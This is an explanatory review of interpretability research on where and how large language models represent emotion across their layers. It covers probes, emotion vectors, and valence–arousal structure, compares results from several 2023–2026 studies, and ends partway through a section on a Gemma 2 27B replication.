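# Emotion in the layers of large language models: where it is represented, how long it lasts and how it is expressed

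## What a layer holds and how emotion is read from it

Large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to continue text by training on very large collections of it. Much of this text expresses emotion, which helps to predict what comes next. For example, a frustrated customer continues a message differently from a satisfied one. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, gives this as a likely reason why models learn to represent emotional states.

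In this report, a model represents an emotion when the numbers it computes differ in a regular way between texts with that emotion and texts without it. Researchers can record these numbers at every stage of processing to find out where in the model a text's emotion becomes readable, how long it stays readable as the text goes on, and how it relates to the emotion in the model's own replies. These methods measure information about emotion and cannot settle whether a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues state that their findings do not imply subjective experience.

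### From text to layers

Before a model processes a text, a separate program cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then looks up each token's list of numbers in a fixed table, the embedding layer. In Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model from Google, each list has 4,608 entries. The list doesn't yet depend on context, so the token "fail" gets the same one in "You always fail" as in "You never fail". Researchers call this stage layer 0.

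The list then passes through the layers proper, of which Gemma 2 27B has 46 and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.2-1B has 16. A layer does not replace the list it receives. It computes an update of the same length and adds it on, so that after layer L a token's list is

h(L) = embedding + update from layer 1 + update from layer 2 + … + update from layer L.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Its value for one token after one layer is that token's hidden state. Because layers only add to the sum, an early layer's contribution stays available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative. The residual stream also has no preferred axes, because rotating the whole space, and the matrices that interact with it to match, would leave the model's output unchanged. A single entry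 in the hidden state therefore need not mean anything by itself, so most researchers look for directions, which combine many entries.

Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens and consists of several heads working in parallel. For each token, a head computes weights, adding up to 1, for that token and every token before it. The head takes the weighted sum of what it reads from those tokens' residual streams and adds the result to the current token's stream. The second part is a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

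Attention is thus the only way one word can affect the hidden state of another. The hidden state of "fail" is the same in "You never fail" and "You always fail" until attention brings in information from the word before. In models of this kind, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the hidden state of "You" contains nothing about "fail", and only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole text.

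Models have different numbers of layers, so researchers often compare layers by depth, a layer's position as a share of the total. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated part of the Claude study on Gemma 2 27B and took "about two-thirds of the way through the model" to mean layer 31 of 46, a depth of 67%.

### Representation, persistence and expression

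Suppose a customer writes angrily that a parcel arrived broken for the third time, and a chatbot answers with a calm apology and a refund form. A researcher could ask whether the hidden states for the customer's message differ from those for a cheerful or frightened message, whether the anger is still readable from the hidden states two hundred tokens into the reply, and what emotion the reply itself expresses. In this case, the reply expresses no emotion, or perhaps regret.

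In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) studied representation, persistence and expression separately in models from the Qwen3 and LLaMA 3 families. For representation, they trained classifiers on the hidden states of the user's text. For persistence, they let the models write replies of up to 512 tokens and tried to recover the user's original emotion from hidden states at various points in the reply. For expression, they had another model, Qwen3-32B, label the emotion in the text of the finished reply.

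A model can represent an emotion without expressing it. One trained to be a courteous assistant, for example, may represent anger clearly but hardly ever write angrily. Mirroring, in which a reply matches the user's emotion, is only one possible outcome, so its absence is not evidence that the model has missed the emotion. To test whether a represented emotion affects the output at all, researchers have to change the hidden states while the model runs, either by copying in states from another text (activation patching) or by adding a chosen direction to them (steering).

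### Which emotions

Any such measurement needs a list of emotions to look for, and the studies take theirs from psychology. The shortest list in common use is Paul Ekman's: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Zhang and Zhong add "neutral" to make seven categories, and acknowledge that the scheme leaves out states such as pride and envy. Robert Plutchik's list has eight primary emotions, Ekman's six plus trust and anticipation. Plutchik also names milder and stronger forms of each, and Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, uses the names of the strongest: ecstasy, admiration, terror, amazement, grief, loathing, rage and vigilance.

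Other researchers don't limit themselves to a few basic emotions. GoEmotions, a dataset of English Reddit comments used in several studies, has 27 emotion categories plus neutral. Sofroniew and colleagues listed 171 emotion words, including "happy", "sad" and "desperate".

Another tradition describes emotions by position instead of by name. Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, arranged them in a circle, with pleasure at 0°, excitement at 45°, arousal at 90°, distress at 135° and displeasure at 180°. The horizontal axis is valence, or how pleasant an emotion is, and the vertical axis is arousal, or how intense or activated it is. Excitement is pleasant and activated, distress is unpleasant and activated, and low-arousal states such as calm or gloom fill the lower half. Terror and rage are both unpleasant and intense, so they lie close together and are hard to tell apart by position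 alone. Hollowell traces the two axes back to Charles Osgood's studies of word meaning in the 1950s. Researchers now compare the arrangement of emotions found inside a model with human ratings of emotion words on the same axes.

Sentiment, the property that software for sorting product reviews has long tried to detect, is roughly valence cut into two halves, positive and negative.

The choice of method affects what a study can find. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, examined seven models on GoEmotions. When they clustered the hidden states without labels, the clearest split was between a largely positive group and a largely negative one. Classifiers trained with the labels still recovered much of the finer distinction between emotions from the same states. A researcher who had used only clustering might have concluded that the models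 represent little more than whether an emotion is positive or negative.

### Reading emotion with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state and predicts an emotion label. The researcher runs many labelled texts through the model, saves the hidden states from one layer, and trains the probe on most of them without changing the model. The share of correct predictions on the remaining texts shows how much information about emotion the probe could extract from that layer. Training a new probe at each layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

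The most common probe is logistic regression. For each emotion e, it learns a list of weights w_e, one for each entry of the hidden state h, and a constant b_e. It then computes the score w_e · h + b_e, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and predicts the emotion with the highest score. Such a probe can only draw flat boundaries between emotions, so high accuracy means that the emotions already lie in fairly separate regions of the space. Zhang and Zhong used a somewhat stronger classifier, a two-layer network, which can also draw curved boundaries. It may find information that a linear probe misses, but more of its accuracy could come from what the classifier itself has learned.

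Zhang and Zhong trained on 90% of their roughly 400,000 texts and tested on the other 10%. Some emotions were much rarer than others, so they duplicated examples of the rare ones in the training set and discarded examples of the common ones in the test set until each emotion had an equal share. With seven equally frequent categories, guessing gives an accuracy of about 14%, which is the baseline for their results.

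Few data sets are that large. Keeman had 80 emotional texts of the ordinary kind, ten for each of Plutchik's eight emotions, and used five-fold cross-validation. This method divides the texts into five parts of 16, with two texts per emotion in each part. It trains the probe on four parts, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Keeman also reports a different score, the AUROC. For a given emotion, this is the probability that the probe ranks a random text with that emotion above a random text without it. Chance is 0.5 whatever the number of emotions, and 1 is a perfect ranking. One therefore cannot compare an AUROC of 0.93 in one study with an accuracy of 93% in another.

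Beating chance is also a weak test, because emotional texts tend to contain emotional words. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports a probe accuracy of 63.6%, where chance was 10%. In the same study, a classifier that used only weighted word counts reached 54.6%. The probe on hidden states was therefore nine percentage points more accurate than the word counts, which is a real gain but much smaller than its 53.6-point lead over chance.

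A text has as many hidden states at each layer as it has tokens, but the probe takes a single list of numbers. Zhang and Zhong use the last token's state, since only that state can draw on the whole text. Keeman puts each text into a question-and-answer format and reads the state at the colon after the word "Answer", just before the model names an emotion. Other studies average over tokens. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, average over every token of the text, while Sofroniew and colleagues start at the 50th token of each story, reasoning that the emotion should be apparent by then. An average draws on states from throughout the text, including early ones that reflect only a few words of context, whereas the last token's state reflects the end of the text and whatever attention has carried there.

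This choice affects what a probe can detect at layer 0. When each text sits inside a chat format, the last token is always the same formatting marker, so its embedding is identical for all texts and a probe at layer 0 can't tell them apart. An average over the embeddings of the user's own words would still carry information about those words.

Researchers call an emotion decodable at a layer if a probe identifies it better than chance in texts the probe was not trained on. This means an outside observer can extract the information, but Khan and colleagues stress that it does not establish that the model itself uses the information.

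### Emotion vectors

The second method trains no classifier. It averages the hidden states of many texts that share an emotion and subtracts what texts of all emotions have in common. What remains is a direction in the space, the emotion vector:

v_e = mean(h given e) − m,

where mean(h given e) is the average hidden state for emotion e and m is the grand mean, the average over all the emotions.

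Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself write short stories in which a character experiences one of the 171 emotions. It wrote 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, 205,200 in total. Because the topics are the same for every emotion, their effect should cancel out in the subtraction. Hollowell had Claude generate a new set of the same size and design, ran it through Gemma 2 27B, and obtained one vector of 4,608 numbers for each emotion at each of the model's 46 layers.

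Suppose each hidden state had two numbers instead of 4,608, and the average hidden states at some layer were (3, 1) for joy, (−1, 2) for fear and (−2, 0) for sadness. The grand mean would be (0, 1). Subtracting it from each average would give the emotion vectors (3, 0) for joy, (−1, 1) for fear and (−2, −1) for sadness.

Suppose a new text has the hidden state (2, 2). Subtracting the grand mean gives (2, 1). To see which emotion this resembles, we compute its cosine similarity with each emotion's vector, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

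- Joy: (2×3 + 1×0) / (√5 × 3) ≈ 0.89
- Fear: (2×(−1) + 1×1) / (√5 × √2) ≈ −0.32
- Sadness: (2×(−2) + 1×(−1)) / (√5 × √5) = −1

The text points in nearly the same direction as joy and exactly opposite to sadness. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a state twice as far from the grand mean in the same direction would score the same. When the strength of the signal matters, researchers instead use the projection, which divides the dot product by the length of the emotion vector only. Here the projection onto joy is 2, and it would be 4 for the state twice as far out.

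The three vectors in the example add up to (0, 0), as they always do when we subtract the unweighted average of the emotion means. Each vector depends on which other emotions are on the list. If we add contentment, with a mean of (4, 1), the grand mean moves to (1, 1) and the vector for fear changes from (−1, 1) to (−2, 1), even though the texts about fear are the same. Khan and colleagues define their vectors slightly differently, as the mean for one emotion minus the average of the means for the others. With K emotions, these vectors point in the same direction but are K/(K − 1) times as long, so cosine similarities stay the same.

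Emotional stories may also differ from one another in ways that have nothing to do with emotion, such as sentence length or the amount of dialogue. Sofroniew and colleagues found that such things could influence the readings, and removed from each vector the directions along which neutral text varies most. They identified these with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each such direction is a principal component, and the first few often summarise a set of vectors with thousands of entries. From the neutral texts the researchers kept as many components as they needed to account for 50% of the variation. If the columns of a matrix U hold these components, each of length 1, the cleaned vector is

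v_e − U Uᵀ v_e,

that is, the vector minus the part of it that lies along the neutral directions.

In the example, suppose neutral texts vary mainly along the second axis, so that U is the single direction (0, 1). Removing U leaves joy at (3, 0) but changes fear to (−1, 0) and sadness to (−2, 0). This removes the unwanted variation, but it also makes fear and sadness point in the same direction, whereas their cosine similarity was 0.32 before. The loss need not be so drastic in a space of thousands of dimensions, but Khan and colleagues took the risk seriously enough to run all their tests on both raw and cleaned vectors. Cleaning improved emotion recognition but did not consistently improve sentiment prediction. In the Claude study, the qualitative findings were the same with or without cleaning.

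### Comparing layers and reading vectors as words

Researchers can also compute the principal components of the emotion vectors themselves, which are the directions along which those vectors differ most, and check whether these directions match human ratings of valence and arousal.

Representational similarity analysis compares two layers, or two models, by computing the cosine similarity between every pair of emotion vectors in each, then measuring how well the two sets of similarities agree. Two layers can encode joy along quite different directions and still match closely if the emotions are related in similar ways in both, for example with joy near excitement and far from grief.

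The logit lens treats a vector from inside the model as if it were the final hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. When Sofroniew and colleagues did this with their vector for "desperate", the highest-scoring tokens included "urgent" and "bankrupt".

### Sentiment before emotion

Researchers applied probes and mean differences to sentiment before they turned to separate emotions. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews only to predict the next byte of text, roughly the next character. The model was a recurrent network, an earlier design that has no attention and carries everything it retains from one character to the next in a single hidden state, here of 4,096 units. In a logistic regression trained on that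 state to classify reviews, one unit stood out. A threshold on this "sentiment neuron" alone sorted IMDB film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. Fixing the unit at a positive or negative value while the model wrote gave the generated reviews the corresponding tone.

Information about sentiment was spread over many of the model's neurons. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by deleting the sentiment neuron and retraining the classifier on the rest. Accuracy fell only from 92.28% to 91.77% on the IMDB reviews, and rose slightly, from 91.76% to 91.87%, on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of single sentences from film reviews. They also drew 100 neurons at random, a thousand times, and found that such a set usually beat the sentiment neuron on its own.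 A good classifier could therefore use the sentiment neuron alone but did not need it. Their test concerns only what a classifier can read, so it does not contradict the finding that the neuron affected what the model wrote.

The same study showed early on that reading only the final state can be unreliable. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence from the Treebank, accuracy with the final state fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to chance. Accuracy with an average over the whole sequence stayed near 89%. On the much longer IMDB reviews, one added word did little harm to accuracy with the final state, but ten reduced it to 50.30%. On the unaltered short texts, the average was less accurate than the final state.

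In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) extended this research to models of the present type, with attention and a residual stream. They studied GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small models, and looked for a direction rather than a single neuron like the one Radford and colleagues had found. They used the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", filling the gaps with either two positive or two negative words. They computed the direction in five ways, including the difference between the positive and negative means, the weights of a logistic regression and the first principal component. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the resulting directions had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 with one another, and of 0.02 or less with a random direction. The mean difference and the logistic regression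 agreed best, at 0.99. In this simple two-way case, the probe and vector methods described above give nearly the same direction.

Tigges and colleagues also tracked how context changes a word's sentiment from layer to layer. They collected 27 examples of negation, such as "You never fail", and measured the negated word along the sentiment direction. "Fail" and "doubt" were negative in the first layers and positive some layers later. With one of the five directions, the negated word changed from negative to positive between the first and tenth layers in 96% of the examples.

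Tigges and colleagues found that the models also stored sentiment at tokens that have none of their own, such as commas, full stops and names, and used it in later predictions. When they removed the sentiment direction from the hidden states of a Pythia model, it lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying sentences from the Treebank. Removing the direction only at the commas caused a 36% loss, nearly half as large. Reading only the emotional words of a text, or only its last word, may therefore miss much of the sentiment the model has stored.

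Even for sentiment, one direction may still be too few. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines this using pairs of texts that describe the same event but vary whether it is presented positively or negatively and how the sentiment is used. A single positive–negative axis is not enough for emotion, because fear, anger and sadness would all fall at the negative end.

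## Which layers emotion can be decoded from

### Accuracy at five depths

Zhang and Zhong built a dataset of about 400,000 short texts in the style of Reddit comments, using Qwen3-32B at every step. They started with 300,000 real English comments, which the model sorted into Ekman's six emotions and neutral. Many were labelled neutral, so the model rewrote some of these to add a chosen emotion while keeping the facts. It also wrote about 60,000 new posts imitating the sorted comments, then labelled all the rewritten and new texts. Finally, Zhang and Zhong removed duplicates, non-English texts and texts of fewer than three words.

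Qwen3-32B rewrote or invented slightly more than half of the emotional texts in the corpus. For fear, the share is about three quarters, with some 23,000 such texts and 6,794 real comments. Text length also varies by emotion, from a median of 12 words for surprise to 27 for sadness, and a probe could use this to tell emotions apart. The labels come from a model, not human annotators. These weaknesses affect the absolute accuracies more than the comparison between layers, since every layer is tested on the same texts.

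Zhang and Zhong then trained their two-layer probe on the last token separately at each of five depths in Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B. Chance accuracy is 14.29%.

| Depth | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA 3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.32% (layer 0) | 14.36% (layer 0) |
| 25% | 63.59% (layer 9) | 73.58% (layer 7) |
| 50% | 72.14% (layer 18) | 77.58% (layer 14) |
| 75% | 79.83% (layer 27) | 77.04% (layer 21) |
| 100% | 78.77% (layer 36) | 76.74% (layer 28) |

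They conclude that the emotional signal emerges early and peaks in the middle of the network. The early rise is clear in both models, but the peak is much less so. In Qwen3-4B, accuracy at the middle layer is 7.7 points lower than at layer 27, three quarters of the way through. In LLaMA 3.2-3B, the middle layer has the highest accuracy, but only by 0.84 points over the last layer. The balanced test set should contain roughly 21,000 texts, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the difference could be real. But it is tiny compared with the 59-point rise over the first quarter of the network, so this curve is better described as a plateau than a peak.

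Five depths are also too few to locate a peak. Even if accuracy has a single peak, that peak could lie anywhere between layers 18 and 36 in Qwen3-4B and between layers 7 and 21 in LLaMA 3.2-3B.

### Why accuracy starts at chance

Zhang and Zhong may have read the formatting marker that ends every text in a chat format, which would explain the first row of the table. The probe would then give the same answer every time and be right once in seven. The row therefore does not show that words carry no emotional information until the model has combined them with their context.

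Their own results suggest this happened. In a separate test on the final layer, they compared texts in the full chat format with raw texts. The chat format gave 78.68% for Qwen3-4B and 76.68% for LLaMA 3.2-3B, both within a tenth of a point of the last row above. Raw text gave 75.12% and 71.45%.

Emotion can be decoded fairly well from the embeddings of the user's words alone. *From Encoding to Generation* reports 54.5% accuracy from averaged embeddings in LLaMA 3.2-3B, where chance was 10%. The steep rise in accuracy at the last token over the first quarter of the network therefore reflects two processes. Attention carries information already present in the words to the last token, and the model also computes information about the emotion that no single word contains. Accuracy at the last token does not show how much each process contributes.

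### A plateau in the middle layers

*From Encoding to Generation* probes every layer of the same model. It uses short descriptions of situations from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of crowdsourced conversations, with 400 descriptions for each of ten emotions. The probe is a logistic regression on each layer's activations, averaged over all tokens. Cross-validation on the training texts selected layer 11 of 28, a depth of 39%, where the probe reached the 63.6% accuracy mentioned earlier. Accuracy was much the same from layer 8 to layer 17 and declined towards the last layer.

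With only 800 held-out texts, the standard error is about 1.7 points, so layer 11 is best treated as one point in a band from 29% to 61% depth. A different measure, which compares the spread between emotions with the spread within each one, peaks at layer 13.

The best layer scores only nine points higher than the averaged embeddings, which do about as well as the study's word-count classifier. In Zhang and Zhong's test of the same model, the best layer scored 63 points higher than layer 0. The two studies used different texts and emotions, but most of the difference in gains must come from the starting point, because an average already includes the emotional words at layer 0, while the last token does not.

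The study also tested whether a few entries of the hidden state hold the information. It compared a dense probe, which can use all 3,072 entries, with a sparse probe, which is trained with a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero. The sparse probe set 63.4% of its weights to zero and still scored 60.9%, less than three points below the dense one. But it still used many entries, including 858 for "lonely" and 1,318 for "afraid". No entry was among the 20 most heavily weighted for all ten emotions.

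This rules out at least any single "emotion neuron" that a probe would need to decode these categories. Each emotion could still have a single direction, since a direction normally combines many entries.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, also found a plateau, in ten instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Phi and Mistral families. They used crowd-enVENT, a set of 6,800 descriptions of events whose writers reported their own emotion from a list of 13. They worded the prompt so that the model's next token would name the emotion, and trained linear probes on the last token at every layer. In Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy rose little after layer 10 of 16. In the other models, too, most of the gain was complete by the middle layers. When Tak and colleagues repeated the analysis on each of the last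 five tokens in the 1B model, the signal grew stronger towards the final token.

Tak and colleagues describe this as evidence that the models have largely settled on an emotion by the middle layers. Accuracy stays high in the later layers, but the study's design partly guarantees this, because they kept only the texts for which the model gave the same answer as the writer (at least 2,700 per model). A model chooses its answer by applying a linear map to the last hidden state and comparing the scores for the emotion words, so a perfect linear classifier must exist at the last layer for texts it answers correctly. The informative part of their result is how early the accuracy gets close to its final level.

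### Attention and feed-forward output

Researchers can also train probes on the output of a layer's attention or feed-forward part alone. Tak and colleagues found that accuracy on the feed-forward output closely followed accuracy on the hidden state. Accuracy on the attention output also rose with depth, but less evenly.

Keeman repeated this in six models and found that attention output scored highest at 43–75% of depth and feed-forward output at 43–97%. He suggests that attention gathers emotional information before the feed-forward networks process it, and that the "middle layers" Tak and colleagues identified may mainly reflect attention. This is plausible because only attention can bring information from earlier tokens to the last one.

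Studies of attention weights have had mixed results. In Llama 3.2 1B, Tak and colleagues found that the last token attended mainly to syntax in the early layers and first attended to emotionally important words in layer 9. Keeman used the same prompt format but found that the token he examined attended mostly to the start-of-text marker, punctuation and the emotion labels in the prompt's worked examples.

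Keeman's peaks are also hard to interpret because almost all the scores are at or near the maximum. On his 80 texts with emotion words, the highest AUROC was at least 0.998 in every model for attention output, feed-forward output and hidden states. For hidden states, the best layer was 56% of the way through the base version of Llama 3 8B and 100% of the way through the instruction-tuned version. Both scored 1.000, so the difference in depth doesn't show that instruction tuning moved emotion to the end of the model.

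Such differences mean little because the data set is small. Each test part has 16 texts, two per emotion, so the AUROC for one emotion uses only 28 comparisons per part, or 1,120 across all eight emotions and five parts. If the final score is a simple average, a single pair in the wrong order lowers it by about 0.0009. The difference between 0.999 and 1.000 is then roughly one pair of texts, and that can decide which layer counts as the peak.

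The layer at which a score first reaches the ceiling is more informative. Keeman also used stories without emotion words to train probes that only had to distinguish emotional from neutral texts. These probes reached the ceiling at 9–38% of depth, while his scores for telling the eight emotions apart peaked later. The layer at which emotion becomes decodable therefore depends partly on how fine a distinction the probe has to make.

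### Early layers and pooled tokens

*LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) reported that positive and negative film reviews were easiest to tell apart in the middle layers of three instruction-tuned Llama models, while six emotions in Twitter messages were easiest to tell apart in the first layers. By the reasoning above, sentiment should instead be readable earlier than separate emotions, because it has only two categories.

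They tried twelve kinds of classifier and six pooling methods, which turn a text's hidden states into a single list of numbers. These included using only the last token's hidden state, and taking the average, maximum or minimum of each entry across the text. The best method on the Twitter messages joined the average, maximum and minimum into one list three times as long.

| Model | Best result with pooled tokens | Best result with the last token |
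|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers) | 78.80%, second layer | 68.30%, eighth layer |
| Llama 3.2 3B (28 layers) | 82.20%, second layer | 69.40%, fifth layer |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | 86.85%, first layer | 68.85%, fifth layer |

Di Palma and colleagues number the layers from zero, so their "layer 0" is the output of the first layer, not the embedding layer. The sizes they report confirm this. When they cut the 8B model off after layer 0 for the Twitter messages, 743 million parameters remained, about 525 million in the embedding table and the other 218 million in one full layer.

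In the 8B model, taking the maximum over all tokens instead of using only the last token raises the best accuracy by 18 points and moves the best layer from the fifth to the first. This is probably because a short message often contains one strongly emotional word, which stands out in its own hidden state from the start. Max pooling picks up that signal directly, while the last token's hidden state contains it only after attention has moved it there.

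The sentiment results depend less on depth than the summary suggests. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the 8B model reached 96.05% after the fourth layer and 95.99% after the fifteenth, a difference of one sentence out of 1,821. On emotion, the 1B model scored 78.80% at both the second layer and the eleventh. The evidence for middle layers is better when the last token is used. The 8B model's best layer was then the twelfth for one of the three collections of reviews and the fifteenth for the other two. Even then, the contrast between sentiment and emotion could be due to the data sets, because film reviews and Twitter messages are such different texts.

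### Whether the prompt asks for the emotion

Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, tried to explain why Tak and colleagues found emotion in the middle layers and Di Palma and colleagues found it in the early ones. They trained logistic regressions on the last token at every layer of five Llama and Gemma models. Each model received the same texts alone, after a short question about the text's emotion, or after a question with two worked examples. They also tested a longer request for the emotion to check whether prompt length mattered.

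These are their accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B on the Twitter messages, at five of the 32 layers:

| Prompt | 1st | 8th | 16th | 24th | 32nd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 49% | 57% | 54% | 51% | 54% |
| Short question | 44% | 63% | 70% | 80% | 79% |
| Question with examples | 43% | 67% | 73% | 77% | 75% |
| Longer request | 48% | 58% | 54% | 54% | 56% |

A classifier that always answered "joy" would score 35%, the share of test messages labelled joy. When the model reads only the message, accuracy is highest in the early layers and never gets far above 57%. When the short question comes before the message, accuracy keeps rising through the layers, reaching about 81% in the last quarter of the model. The layers where emotion can be decoded most accurately therefore depend on whether the question is included.

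On crowd-enVENT, the data set of Tak and colleagues, the effect is similar but smaller. With the text alone, accuracy reaches 69% by the eighth layer and stays between 69% and 73% after that. With the short question, it reaches 81% by the sixteenth layer and stays near that level.

Maheswaran and Desarkar propose that the last layers prepare the next token. The model has to keep the emotion available through the final layer if that token should be an emotion word, but other information can replace it if the text simply continues.

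The longer request does not fit this account well. It also asks the model to infer the emotion, yet the results look almost the same as with no request. Maheswaran and Desarkar correctly use it to show that extra length cannot explain the advantage of the worked examples, but it also shows that asking for the emotion is not enough to produce the late rise. The wording may matter, since both successful prompts ask a direct question and the longer one gives an instruction. The prompt also cannot explain all of the early result, because Maheswaran and Desarkar read only the last token, while Di Palma and colleagues got their highest scores by pooling.

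In Maheswaran and Desarkar's results on everyday dialogues, accuracy reaches 100% by the third layer of Gemma 2 9B and stays there, but never exceeds 74% in Gemma 2 2B. They attribute this to model size. Perfect accuracy is unusual on conversations with human labels, so something in the data may also be responsible, such as similar dialogues in the training and test sets.

They then tested whether emotion is represented the same way across different collections of text. For each emotion, they paired texts that express it with texts that express another emotion, subtracted the hidden states within each pair, and took the first principal component of the differences as the emotion's vector. They tested each vector by measuring how often a text with the emotion had a larger projection onto the vector than a text without it, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

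Vectors from a collection of situations written by a language model worked on the other collections about as well as those collections' own vectors. On crowd-enVENT, both kinds of vector reached 86–97% in Llama 3.1 8B. On the Twitter messages, the vectors from the model-written situations did slightly better than the messages' own vectors for fear, sadness and surprise. The best results came from the second half of the model, mostly from its last third. In Gemma 2 9B, vectors for the same emotion from different collections had little in common in the early layers, where some pointed in opposite directions, but became similar from the middle layers on.

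Each prompt in this test asked for the emotion and ended with "Answer:". The similarity between collections in the late layers may therefore reflect the answer the model is about to give, regardless of the kind of text. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) provides broader evidence that LLaMA 3.1 represents emotion similarly across texts. It derived emotion directions from neutral sentences rewritten to express several emotions, and found similar subspaces in eight data sets spanning several languages and writing styles.

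### From the tone of words to the text ahead

A probe only tests whether a label can be recovered from a given layer. To look more closely at what Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents at different depths, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts and tracked the strength of their emotion vectors across tokens and layers.

In one pair of prompts, a user says that their marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then adds the same sentence about a big anniversary party. At the word "hard" or "good", the activation of the "happy" vector differed most in the early layers. Over the words about the party, it hardly differed in the early layers but did differ in the late ones. The late-layer difference was especially clear at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply, where the model has to prepare either congratulations or something more careful.

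In another pair of prompts, a user feels great after taking either 1,000 mg or a dangerous 8,000 mg of Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The early layers showed no systematic difference at the digit that changed, since neither "1" nor "8" has much emotional tone. In the late layers, the "terrified" vector was stronger for the larger dose. This fits the danger of the situation and the alarmed reply that should follow. It cannot reflect an emotion the user expresses, because the user is cheerful in both versions.

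Negation also took effect between the early and late layers. At the emotion word, the emotion's vector was about as strong after "not feeling" as after "feeling" in the early layers, but by the late layers it was nearly zero after "not feeling". Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote 16 scenarios in which two people have different emotions and a later sentence refers back to them. At a word such as "her", the vector for that person's emotion was weak in the early layers and grew stronger in the later ones, as the model retrieved what the text had said about her.

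They conclude that early layers encode the emotional tone of individual words, and that later layers use the context to represent the emotion relevant to the upcoming text. Even the late representations concern the current or next phrase rather than a lasting mood of the user or the assistant. The evidence is a few purpose-written prompts in a single model, but it agrees with what Tigges and colleagues found for negation in much smaller models.

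### How far the results conflict

If the content changes with depth, probes on two layers can be equally accurate for different reasons. A probe may detect an angry word in an early layer, an unfair situation in a middle layer, and in the last layer the word "anger" that the model is about to write. All three would be scored as correct if the text is labelled angry.

Much of the disagreement about which layers represent emotion comes from differences in what the studies measured, so their findings can all be true of the same Llama model. Di Palma and colleagues pooled all the tokens of short messages, so their probes could use emotional words directly and could decode emotion from the first layers. Tak and colleagues read the last token after a question, which held most of the necessary information by the middle layers. Maheswaran and Desarkar's results for the late layers concern vectors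 that carry over from one collection of texts to another when the model has to name the emotion.

The studies disagree about how much decoding accuracy falls in the last layers when the prompt doesn't ask for the emotion. *From Encoding to Generation* reports a clear decline. Zhang and Zhong found a loss of about one point, and Maheswaran and Desarkar found none on crowd-enVENT and a few points on Twitter. A decline could occur because the model replaces emotional information it no longer needs. Averaging over tokens may also contribute, since most tokens in a text precede a word unrelated to emotion. To separate these explanations, a study would have to vary both the prompt and the tokens read on the same texts, and none of these did.

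## How emotions are arranged relative to one another at different depths

To study how emotions are arranged, researchers compare emotion vectors with one another and check the result against human ratings. A probe tests whether emotions can be told apart at a given layer, but it doesn't show which ones lie close together. It might separate fear, anger and joy equally well whether fear lay next to anger or next to joy.

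### Valence and arousal in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Several studies reuse the design of Sofroniew and colleagues, who derived each of their 171 emotion vectors from 1,200 stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The stories for every emotion covered the same 100 topics, including a student whose scholarship application fails and a neighbour who wants to install a fence. The prompt forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue and setting.

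About two-thirds of the way through the model, similar emotions have similar vectors. Fear is close to anxiety and sadness is close to grief, while joy and sadness have a negative cosine similarity. The first principal component accounts for about 27% of the variation among the vectors and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounts for about 14% and separates angry and playful states from serene and reflective ones.

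The researchers checked whether these components match valence and arousal by comparing them with human ratings that James Russell and Albert Mehrabian published in 1977, which cover 45 of the 171 emotions. The first component correlates with rated valence at r = 0.81 and the second with rated arousal at r = 0.66. Despite this good match, the two components together account for only about 41% of the variation among the 171 emotion vectors.

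Sofroniew and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to compare 14 evenly spaced layers from the central part of the model. The arrangement of emotions was fairly stable from the early-middle layers to the late ones. They found none of this surprising, and expected that even a simple embedding model applied to the stories might show a similar structure.

### Gemma 2 27B, layer by layer

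Hollowell tested both the result and that expectation on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which was not trained as an assistant. Hollowell read 300 of the newly generated stories and judged that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion.

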